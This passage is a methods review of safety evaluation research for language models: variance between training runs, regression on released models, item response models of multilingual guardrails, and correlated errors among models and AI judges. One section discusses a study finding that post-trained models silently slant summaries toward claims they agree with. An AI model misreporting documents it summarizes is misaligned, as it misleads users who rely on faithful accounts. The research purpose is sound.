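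Changing the safety data altered the pattern of failures far more than repeating pretraining did. For one recipe, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public datasets. Models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data correlated at 0.558 (0.537 to 0.577). Models that differed in both pretraining run and safety data correlated at 0.470 (0.446 to 0.490).

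The two sets of safety data differ in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which property of the data mattered. For instance, the original set contained about 10,000 refusals of harmless requests and the replacement contained none. Twins still agreed more closely than models from separate runs, by 0.175 with the original data and 0.178 with the replacement.

### How often models fail

The data recipe affects how often a model fails more than it affects which prompts it fails on. Chang and colleagues split the variance in the 150 models' average failure rates into three parts. The last column shows the same calculation with a second classifier, Qwen3Guard, as the judge.

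| Source of variance | Share | 95% interval | Share with the second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12 to 70% | 23% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16 to 59% | 49% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11 to 37% | 28% |

The intervals overlap widely, and the pretraining run ranks first with the second judge, so Chang and colleagues do not claim that any of the three matters most. With either judge, however, training randomness (the pretraining run and the post-training seed together) accounts for a large part of the variation.

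The same variances show how many models a comparison of two recipes needs. On the first judge's scale, the standard deviation is 3.5 points between recipes, $\sigma_B$ = 2.7 points between pretraining runs of one recipe, and $\sigma_P$ = 2.1 points between post-training seeds. If a researcher trains $n_B$ base models per recipe and gives each $n_P$ post-training seeds, the standard error of the recipe's average failure rate is

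$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_B n_P}}$$

| Pretraining runs per recipe | Post-training seeds per run | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 |
| 12 | 1 | about 1 |

With one model per recipe, the typical error of 3.44 points is about as large as the typical difference between recipes, so comparing one model from each of two recipes can easily put them in the wrong order. This happened in 23.4% of comparisons (95% interval 17.6 to 29.3%), judged against the average of all six models per recipe. The true rate may be slightly higher, because those averages include the models being compared. The error rate was still 14.8% when the recipes' averages were at least 2 points apart.

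Additional post-training seeds help less than additional pretraining runs, because they cannot average out the chance effects of a single pretraining run. However, they take much less processor time. Chang and colleagues needed about 745 hours to repeat one pretraining run and about 30 hours to post-train one model.

If models A and B came from the same recipe and varied as much as the models above, their failure rates would typically differ by 3.44 × √2, or about 5 points, through training randomness alone. That is too little to explain a gap of 18 points, but it could explain a gap of 5 points, even if the evaluator had used enough requests to make sampling noise negligible. Standard errors calculated from the number of requests do not include this variation, because they measure uncertainty about two particular sets of weights, not about the recipes that produced them.

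The ranking of attacks also varies between runs. The type of jailbreak that succeeded most often on one model also ranked first on its twin in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% of pairs when the second model came from another run of the same recipe. A developer who repeats pretraining after testing a checkpoint would need to run the safety tests again.

### The same seed does not reproduce the same model

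A seed fixes a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. To test whether repeating a run with the same seed reproduces the model, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed. They post-trained the original and both repeats four times each.

Models from different runs with this seed correlated at 0.844 (0.835 to 0.853). For the same data recipe, twins correlated at 0.985 and models from different seeds at 0.814. Reusing the seed therefore produced only about 18% of the extra agreement that twins had over models from different seeds.

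The cause is probably the same kind of rounding difference that makes responses vary at temperature 0. Each weight update builds on the last, so tiny differences can grow. In a test of the first 100 steps, runs with the same seed already differed slightly after the first update. By the end of pretraining, the distance between the repeated runs' weights and the original run's weights was about 94% of the distance between the weights of two runs with different seeds.

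A change of hardware does not seem to explain the result. Chang and colleagues used different machines from Magnusson and colleagues, but their two repeated runs correlated with each other at only 0.851, which was not significantly higher than the first repeated run's correlation with the original. The small benefit of sharing a seed may not be general, because on harmless prompts, models from the same seed agreed slightly less than models from different seeds.

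Chang and colleagues also trained one model with the original's initial weights and another run's data order, and a second with that other run's initial weights and the original's data order. Pairs of models correlated at 0.822 when they shared only the initial weights or only the data order, and at 0.823 when they shared neither, so sharing one of the two made no detectable difference.

Other studies have found that varying either the initial weights or the data order alone is enough to produce most of the variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small models five times under each of three conditions and measured the standard deviation of their prediction error. It was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that models with 1.3 billion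 weights varied greatly in benchmark accuracy even when the order of the data was fixed.

Dividing the variation between initial weights and data order therefore makes little sense. In the first of these studies, each source alone produced at least three quarters of the full variance, so their contributions add up to far more than 100%. A small disturbance from either source, or from rounding, seems enough to make pretraining end with a different set of weights.

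Post-training is far more repeatable than pretraining. When Chang and colleagues post-trained the same 12 combinations of base model and seed a second time, with a small change in how the software divided the work among processors, the corrected correlation between the two versions was 0.9999. Researchers who want to reproduce a model's pattern of failures therefore need its base weights, and the pretraining data, code and seed are a poor substitute.

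### Limits of the twin result

The judge, WildGuard, wrongly counted many refusals as failures. It put the average failure rate at 0.528, but when two authors labeled a sample of responses by hand, the corrected estimate was 0.278 (0.230 to 0.324). Inflating all of a model's failure rates by the same factor would leave its correlations unchanged. But twins often write nearly identical responses, so the judge could make the same mistake on both and exaggerate their agreement.

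To check this, the same two authors labeled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. In their labels, the correlation was 0.635 between twins and 0.479 between models from separate runs of the same recipe. These figures are lower than before because they come from only three responses per prompt and are not corrected for noise. The difference of 0.156 has an interval from 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect of the pretraining run is probably real. The judge's labels gave a difference of 0.203 on the same responses. With only 100 prompts, the check cannot rule out that the judge's labels considerably inflate the effect.

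All the models have at most 1 billion weights, and all went through versions of one post-training procedure. Larger models might vary less between runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The probabilities first converged and then diverged. Late in training, they converged again in the larger models but not in the smaller ones.

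Chang and colleagues' results on model size are ambiguous. The difference between twins and models from separate runs was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The lower figure at 1 billion could mean the pretraining run matters less in larger models, but the smallest models failed on most prompts, which left less room for their patterns to differ, and the second judge found a smaller difference at 150 million weights than at 1 billion. Nobody has repeated the twin design on models near the size of commercial ones.

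### What this means for branching experiments

A branching experiment removes chance variation in earlier training from the comparison, because every branch inherits the same parent checkpoint. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, a parent that happened to refuse unusually often would have raised the refusal rates of both the web and safety branches. The variation that Chang and colleagues found between pretraining runs is therefore no reason to dismiss the 8.2-point difference in erosion.

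The safety text might have had a different effect on another parent model if its effect depends on the pretraining run. The twin design cannot measure this interaction, because every base model received the same safety training. It shows only that separate runs of one recipe can fail in different ways after identical safety training, which makes an interaction plausible.

Studies that repeated a training choice across runs have found both stable and unstable effects. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a short period of training on artificial sequences before ordinary pretraining. With three different random seeds, this extra training raised average benchmark accuracy by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either harm or benefit. *Instability of LLM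 Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested a similar method in several languages and found that the same setup sometimes made training more efficient in one run and less efficient in another.

Lu and colleagues' result is partly protected from this problem. The safety text reduced erosion in both Pythia and OLMo, and the additional training runs that controlled for repetition and order gave results in the same direction. The size of the effect is less certain. It was 14.8 points in Pythia and 8.2 in OLMo, but the comparison cannot show why the sizes differ, because the models differ in architecture, data and pretraining run.

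Training on each window also adds some randomness. As a rough upper estimate, if two branches differed by chance as much as two complete pretraining runs in the twin study, the standard deviation of the gap between them would be 2.7 × √2, or 3.8 points. The observed gap of 8.2 points would be about twice that. Branches that share 99% of their training should differ less, but nobody has measured how much less. The two studies also used different prompts and scoring.

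A stronger design would start from several pretraining runs of the same recipe, create a web branch and a safety branch from each, and repeat the window training with different data orders. The average difference between the branches would estimate the effect of the safety text for that recipe, and the spread across pretraining runs would show how much the effect depends on the starting run. Magnusson and colleagues have published checkpoints from three full runs for each of their 25 recipes, so researchers could do this with 1-billion-weight models without pretraining one from scratch.

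## Inferring causes from models already released

Branching experiments give stronger evidence about training than comparisons of finished models do, but few people can afford to train large models for an experiment. Researchers can instead collect models that developers have already released, record each one's settings, and use regression to estimate how results vary with each setting.

### Regression on documented settings

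Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* for 92 open base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion weights. They used papers, blog posts and configuration files to record each model's size, architecture, number of training tokens, and the shares of its pretraining data that came from the web, code, books, reference works and academic writing.

For each of 12 benchmarks, they fitted a regression made of many small decision trees, which can represent interactions between settings, and tested it on models left out of the fitting. Scores usually improve with model size and the amount of training data, so they compared a regression that used only those two settings with one that could use all of them. The additional settings reduced the average prediction error on every benchmark, by 3 to 28%. On TruthfulQA, the error fell from 2.75 to 2.29 percentage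 points. Guessing the median score for every model gave an error of only 3.72 points, so the models' scores on this test did not differ much.

Two of the associations concerned training data. Models with more than 20 to 25% code in their pretraining data did better at programming but worse on several tests of ordinary language. Models that generated more web-like text scored lower on TruthfulQA.

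A setting can improve predictions of a model's evaluation results without affecting those results. Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to divide each prediction among the settings, so a setting with no effect can still receive a share. For example, they observed that recent models trained on synthetic data, such as Phi and SmolLM, generate more question words. If those models also wrote less web-like text and were more truthful for some other reason, the regression would attribute their truthfulness to the lack of web text.

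To check the regression, Liu and colleagues trained models with 460 million weights on different data mixtures, for 10 billion tokens each. As the regression had predicted, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell as the share of web text rose. But a finer measure, based on the probabilities the models gave to the answers, was slightly better at 50% web text than at 30%. This small experiment therefore partly supported the hypothesis that the regression had suggested. Liu and colleagues say that causal claims need experiments.

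The study demonstrated the method on older models and mostly on capability benchmarks. It left out all post-trained models, and the benchmark closest to a safety evaluation was TruthfulQA. A similar regression for refusal rates would need records of post-training, since post-training sharply reduced Olmo 3's unsafe answers.

### Estimating a data mixture from generated text

Many developers do not publish their data mixtures, so Liu and colleagues tried to estimate them from text the models generated. Pretraining teaches a base model to predict its training data, so the text it generates without a prompt should resemble that data. The researchers gave each model only the start-of-text token, sampled 5,000 to 10,000 texts at temperature 1, and used another language model to sort them into web text, code, books and other categories. On 300 documents from real training data, this classifier's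 labels agreed well with a person's (a kappa of 0.746).

The estimated share of web text had a correlation of 0.916 with the actual share, so it accounts for about 84% of the variance between models. That is good enough to tell a model trained mostly on web text from one trained mostly on other sources. But the estimates could still be wrong in absolute terms, since the correlation would be the same if every estimate were 20 points too high. Finer features of style, such as sentence length, matched the training data less well.

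Liu and colleagues kept these estimates as separate features instead of using them to fill gaps in the documentation. The association with TruthfulQA comes from the estimates, so strictly speaking it concerns what the models write rather than what their developers trained them on. The method would also be harder to apply to a finished assistant, because post-training changes what a model writes.

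### Twelve models but only four cases

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether more examples of refusal in supervised fine-tuning make models safer. In this hypothetical case, four developers have each released three models, and each developer uses one safety recipe for all its models.

| Developer | Refusal examples, share of fine-tuning data | Compliance with harmful requests, three models | Average |
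|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1% | 23%, 24%, 25% | 24% |
| Q | 2% | 13%, 14%, 15% | 14% |
| R | 3% | 17%, 18%, 19% | 18% |
| S | 4% | 9%, 10%, 11% | 10% |

In a regression that treats the 12 models as independent, each additional percentage point of refusal examples lowers compliance by 3.8 points (standard error 0.9). If refusal examples had no effect, chance would produce a slope this steep in about one study in 700.

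But the researcher has observed only four recipes. P's three models have almost the same compliance rate because they share almost all their settings, so the second and third add little information about what a different recipe would do. Counting 12 cases is therefore the same mistake as counting ten responses to one request as ten requests. A regression on the four averages gives the same slope with a standard error of 1.9, and a slope this steep would occur by chance 18% of the time.

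More developers would reduce the standard error but would not remove the confounding. Developer S, which uses the most refusal examples, may also filter its pretraining data most strictly. Because each developer uses the same recipe for all its models, a regression cannot separate the recipe's effect from the effects of anything else the developer does to all of them. With four developers, the regression can estimate at most three such effects, even if each developer releases a hundred models.

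### Random effects for the developer

The standard correction for clustering adds a term for the developer. For model *m* from developer *d*, with a share $x_d$ of refusal examples, the compliance rate is

$$y_{dm} = \mu + \beta x_d + u_d + \varepsilon_{dm}$$

Here $\mu$ is the baseline, $\beta$ is the effect of refusal examples, and $\varepsilon_{dm}$ is whatever is particular to one model. The random effect $u_d$ is a departure shared by all of developer *d*'s models. The regression treats these departures as draws from a normal distribution and estimates their spread. In the example, this gives a standard error of 1.9, the same as the regression on averages. Random effects are more useful when a setting also varies within developers, as model size often does, because the regression can then combine comparisons within and between developers.

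The correction assumes that $u_d$ is unrelated to $x_d$. If developers who use more refusal examples also filter their data more strictly, the estimate of $\beta$ will include part of the effect of filtering. The researcher could instead estimate a separate baseline for each developer, which removes the effect of everything that developer's models have in common. But in this example the models also share a recipe, so no variation would remain from which to estimate its effect.

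Real collections of models can be even more clustered. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Many entries are fine-tuned, merged or quantized versions of a few original models. Treating such entries as independent makes results look too precise, a problem the paper calls pseudo-replication. The paper divides the variance in scores on six capability benchmarks as follows.

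| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Type of post-training or deployment | 1.9% |
| Interactions between these | 27.3% |
| Remainder | 15.0% |

The contributor (the source of the submission) explains about twice as much variance as the architecture. But contributors also differ in training data, computing power, tuning and documentation, and Hardy and colleagues warn against reading the contributor effect as the causal effect of a person. Including the contributor in a regression makes the error bars reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but does not show which of these differences matters.

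They also allowed the effect of model size to vary between groups of models. The effect's standard deviation across groups was about 94% of its average, so the average would be a poor guide to what a particular developer would gain from a larger model. The average effect of refusal examples could be a poor guide for the same reason.

### Comparisons within a family

Comparing models within one family holds more settings fixed than comparing models across families. Two sizes of a model share a developer and usually much of their training recipe, but they come from separate pretraining runs. Successive checkpoints of one model also share the pretraining run.

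Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of comparison in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. The paper's subtitle, "How Alignment Training Causes Language Models to Silently Override Task Faithfulness", is a causal claim. They asked models to summarize 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differ only in their central claim, which the model should agree with in one and reject in the other. A faithful summary reports the claim in both cases, though it may add a separate disclaimer. The faithfulness gap is the share of faithful summaries when the model agrees minus the share when it disagrees.

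All 22 checkpoints in the study, drawn from eight families, had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 points. The families are not all independent, since Tulu 3 is a post-trained version of Llama 3.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but it differs from the other models in too many ways for the comparison to show why.

In all five families with two sizes, the larger finished model had a larger gap. In Llama 3.1, the gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion weights and 26.1 with 70 billion. But after supervised fine-tuning alone, the larger Tulu 3 model had a smaller gap than the smaller one, at 4.2 points compared with 6.3. The effect of size may therefore depend on later training. The next table follows four models through post-training.

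| Gap (points) | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Preference optimization widened the gap in all four models, by 6 to 27 points. Differences in pretraining cannot explain this, because each checkpoint continues from the previous one. However, all four models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so the results cover only one developer's recipes. Preference optimization also introduces new data and a new training objective together. Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that a different algorithm trained on the same preferences might have had the same effect.

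To test the role of safety data directly, they repeated Tulu 3's post-training on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, with and without the safety examples. These are the gaps after preference optimization.

| Documents | With safety data | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety topics | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| Facts and mathematics | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Subjective topics | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| All | 21.8 | 20.2 |

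Safety data accounts for 7.5 points of the 40.4-point gap on safety topics, but only 1.6 points of the 21.8-point gap overall, because removing it widened the gap on facts and mathematics. Zahraei and colleagues report one result per condition, so training randomness could explain the 1.6-point overall difference.

The causal claim is weak if "alignment training" means training on safety examples, which explain less than a fifth of the gap even on safety topics. It is stronger if the phrase means post-training in general, since preference optimization widened the gap in every model tracked. The contribution of supervised fine-tuning is less certain because none of the 22 checkpoints is a base model, so there is no measurement of the gap before fine-tuning.

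In another experiment, Zahraei and colleagues reran preference optimization with examples that favored faithful summaries, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This shows that preference data can reduce the gap, but not that the original preference data created it, because the new data could also reduce a gap that had another cause.

### Item response models

Raw compliance rates can also mislead because they depend on the prompts and languages in the test. Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same answers. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applied one to 61 configurations of 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. A configuration is a model with particular sampling settings, such as a temperature of 0.4 or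 1.3. Each configuration gave ten responses to each of 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages, for a total of about 1.9 million responses.

The probability that configuration *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L* is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The first two terms describe the configuration, where $\theta_j$ is its general robustness and $\delta_{jL}$ is how much more or less robust it is in language *L* than in English. The other three describe the test, where $\beta_i$ is the prompt's difficulty in English, $\gamma_L$ is the language's general difficulty, and $\tau_{iL}$ is any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the prompt separates robust configurations from weak ones.

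Suppose a configuration has a robustness of 1 and a prompt has a difficulty of −1 in English, with $\alpha_i$ = 1. The probability of a safe response is then σ(2), or 88%. In Swahili it falls to σ(1), or 73%. This result alone can't show whether the language, the translated prompt or the configuration caused the drop, but comparing it with the other results can. If every configuration does worse on every Swahili prompt, $\gamma_L$ captures the drop. If every configuration does worse on this prompt only, $\tau_{iL}$ captures it, and if only this configuration does worse, across all the Swahili prompts, $\delta_{jL}$ does. These comparisons are possible because every configuration answered every prompt in every language.

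The data still do not determine all the terms without further assumptions, because making Swahili one unit harder and every Swahili prompt one unit easier would leave the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the language terms to zero for English, chose 40 prompts that seemed about equally hard in every language, and assumed that most values of $\tau_{iL}$ are near zero. The choice of reference language affects which prompts have the largest values of $\tau_{iL}$. When they compared the top 100 under two different reference languages, on average only 38% of the prompts on either list were on both.

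Large values of $\tau_{iL}$ helped identify faults in the test itself, such as a translation that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variance in $\tau_{iL}$, so such errors account for only a few extreme cases.

The study also found that 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, although earlier research had found models less safe in languages with little training data. The 22 came from only three developers: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok's configurations complied with 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Few of Grok's safe responses came from failing to understand the prompt, and the pattern also appeared on a second set of prompts.

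Zhang and colleagues do not know what causes this reversal. They suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently, but the item response model has no term for training data or training stages. The same low $\theta_j$ could come from fewer refusal examples, a different reward in reinforcement learning, or an unlucky training run. A difference between two configurations of the same model, however, can come only from sampling settings or noise.

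Predictions for unfamiliar models show the same limit. Zhang and colleagues measured how often their model gave a randomly chosen safe response a higher probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. It did so 94% of the time when they hid a random fifth of the data, compared with 89% for the best simpler method. When they hid a whole model family, the figure was 83%, compared with 86% for simply looking up how safely the other families had responded to each prompt in each language. The estimated robustness of four developers' models provides little information about a fifth developer's.

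A researcher could also regress the estimates of $\theta_j$ on documented training settings. Differences in prompts and languages would no longer distort the outcome, as they do when it is a raw compliance rate. But for settings that vary only between developers, the 61 configurations would still provide just five cases.

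## Agreement between models and the bias they share

The methods described so far explain why models get different results, but they cannot detect shared bias, which is an error in the same direction in all the models or in the evaluation itself. If a judge counts polite refusals as compliance, every model looks less safe than it is. If several models learned the same misconception from the same web pages, they will agree on the same wrong answer.

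### Comparisons and averages

The measured compliance rate of model *j* is

$$y_j = t_j + b + e_j$$

where $t_j$ is the true rate, $b$ is the shared bias and $e_j$ is the error specific to that model. Subtracting one model's result from another's removes $b$, but averaging the results of several models leaves it in full:

$$y_B - y_A = (t_B - t_A) + (e_B - e_A), \qquad \bar{y} = \bar{t} + b + \bar{e}$$

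Suppose the judge adds 5 points to every model's compliance rate. Leaving aside model-specific error, models A and B, which scored 12% and 30%, have true rates of 7% and 25%. The bias leaves the 18-point gap unchanged but raises the average from 16% to 21%. It would not mislead a customer choosing between the two models, but a regulator that allowed at most 10% compliance would wrongly reject A. The bias cancels only if the judge is equally strict with both models, which was not true of the judges that Beyer and colleagues compared.

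A bias that all the models share does not affect the spread between them. Ten models could all score between 20% and 22% when their true rates are between 5% and 7%. Close agreement therefore does not limit how large the shared error could be. Climate scientists face the same problem when they average related climate models.

Checks based on random error miss this bias too. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark that covers several countries, tested its judge by flipping labels at random in 1,000 simulations. The models' ranking barely changed, but the paper notes that this does not rule out systematic bias.

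### The effective number of models

The shared bias can differ from one question to the next, since models may have a common misconception about one topic and none about another. On question *i*, the error of model *j* is then $b_i + e_{ij}$. If the two parts are unrelated, the correlation between two models' errors across questions is the shared part of the variance:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(b)}{\mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

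Suppose *M* models answer the same questions, each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The variance of their sum contains *M* variances of $\sigma^2$ and *M*(*M* − 1) covariances of $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $M^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right)$$

As *M* grows, the second term disappears and the variance levels off at $r\sigma^2$. The effective number of models is the number of independent models whose average would have the same variance:

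$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)r}$$

With ten models and *r* = 0.68, this is 10/7.12, or about 1.4. Even with an unlimited number of models, it would be only 1/*r*, or about 1.5.

The value of 0.68 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, in which Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on questions from TruthfulQA. It is the average correlation between repeated runs of the same model. The average between different models was 0.40, which makes ten models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. They also simulated a prediction market in which copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers. The market's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with 5 to 40 copies, no better than the 70.2% of a single copy.

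A correlation coefficient cannot detect a constant offset, because its formula first subtracts each model's average error. If every estimate rose by 10 points, *r* would stay the same. The mean squared error of the average includes the offset, $\bar{b}$, as a separate term:

$$\bar{b}^2 + \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right)$$

If 100 models have uncorrelated errors with a standard deviation of 20 points, the random error of their average has a standard deviation of only 2 points. If every model also has the same constant offset of 10 points, the average would still be wrong by about 10 points, even though the effective number of models is 100.

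### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair, it uses only the questions both models got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
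|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures assume that a model picks at random among the wrong options. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong options are more plausible than others, so part of the excess agreement could come from the questions rather than from anything the models share.

A regression then related agreement to the features of each pair of models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points more. On Helm, where the architecture was often unknown, sharing a developer was associated with only 2.2 points more. Also on Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors 13.5 points more often than two average models, compared with 5.0 points more often on Hugging Face.

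Accurate models may share more errors because they have learned the same things. But the questions that two accurate models both miss are unusually hard, and the answer key may be wrong for some of them. On those questions, the models would agree on the right answer and the leaderboard would count both answers as errors.

Some pairs of models agree for no known reason. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong on HELM, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

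Models' errors seem to correlate even more strongly in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "Yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The questions had already resolved, some as early as 2019, and Spiro warns that the models may have seen the answers in training. Excluding the 27.1% of questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence changed the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78. This does not remove questions whose answers only one or two models had seen.

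A larger problem is that each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Suppose half the questions resolve "Yes" and two programs answer with random numbers between 0 and 1. Their errors would correlate at 0.75, even though their forecasts are unrelated. The models were far more accurate than random numbers, but a correlation of 0.77 between their errors is still weak evidence that they share a bias. Calculating the correlation separately for questions that resolved "Yes" and "No" would remove this effect.

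All three models overestimated the probability of "Yes" on average, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would still give a probability about 11 points too high. Correlations between the models could not have shown this shared bias, so the average errors are more informative.

### Models as judges

Shared mistakes distort an evaluation when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. The table gives a hypothetical example in which the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly.

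| Model under test | Correct answers | Correct where the judge is right | Same mistake as the judge | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, unrelated | 60 | 55 | 9 | 64 |
| Weaker, related | 60 | 55 | 14 | 69 |
| Stronger | 90 | 76 | 4 | 80 |

The judge accepts mistakes that it shares and rejects correct answers to questions that it gets wrong. It therefore overrates weaker models, especially related ones, and underrates models stronger than itself. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on HELM, where the judge greatly inflated the scores of some models from its own developer.

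This bias does not cancel when an evaluator compares models. In the example, the two weaker models are equally accurate, but their scores end up 5 points apart, and the gap between the stronger model and the unrelated weaker one shrinks from 30 points to 16. Something similar could happen in a safety evaluation, where a judge labels responses instead of answering questions. If a model and a related judge both fail to recognize that certain instructions are dangerous, the model will provide them and the judge will label the response as safe.

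Evaluators often use a panel of judges to reduce the effect of such errors. Kohli found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) that this can help very little. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

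Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that choose the better of two responses.

| Judges | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five small open models and six frontier models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

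The three strong judges amount to fewer independent votes than the small ones but are right far more often. Ties count as incorrect, which lowers the first figure. The effective number of votes therefore measures how much the votes repeat one another, not how accurate they are.

The effective number of judges can rise even as their decisions get worse. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on items where judges biased toward one position, such as the first response, had supported the rejected response. When they reversed 20% of labels, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while the majority decision became less reliable.

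Ignoring the correlation also makes results look too certain. In repeated samples of 100 pairs of responses, a test that treated all 1,000 votes from ten judges as independent found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that used one observation per pair.

### Developer names and independence

An evaluator who wants independent judges might choose models from different developers. The studies differ on how much this helps. The table compares how strongly errors correlate within and between developers or model families.

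| Judges | Same developer or family | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine judges | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 configurations | 0.53 | 0.34 |

In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, a judge's developer gives some indication of which other judges it agrees with. This may be partly because some of the configurations are similar models with different prompts. In Kohli's data, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

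Even organizations with separate owners and staff may license the same model or train on the same public text. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should measure independence for each pair of models rather than assume it because the organizations are separate.

Finding out whether two models tend to fail on the same questions normally requires questions with known answers, but the models' ordinary writing may also help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They measured how differently two models write by how much space was saved when their responses were compressed together, after correcting for how often each character appears. Compression shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so it saves more space when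 two texts have many patterns in common.

Models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). Because the evidence is observational, it does not show that choosing models that write differently would improve a panel.

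### Does preference optimization cause the correlation?

Begin and colleagues claim that preference optimization is the main cause of correlated errors. They compared checkpoints of the same model before and after that stage.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| A Llama 3 8B model | 0.18 | 0.64 |

Differences in pretraining cannot explain the increase within a row. The third row is less convincing than the others because its earlier checkpoint was right only 54.3% of the time on questions with two options. That is close to guessing, and errors from random guessing are uncorrelated.

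However, every figure in the table is a correlation between repeated runs of one checkpoint. It measures how consistently a model answers, which also depends on temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.85 to 0.54. The experiment supports the claim that preference optimization makes a model repeat its own mistakes, but not that it makes models from different developers share mistakes, because the 0.40 correlation between different models comes only from finished models. Testing that would require measuring the correlation between two developers' models before and after preference optimization.

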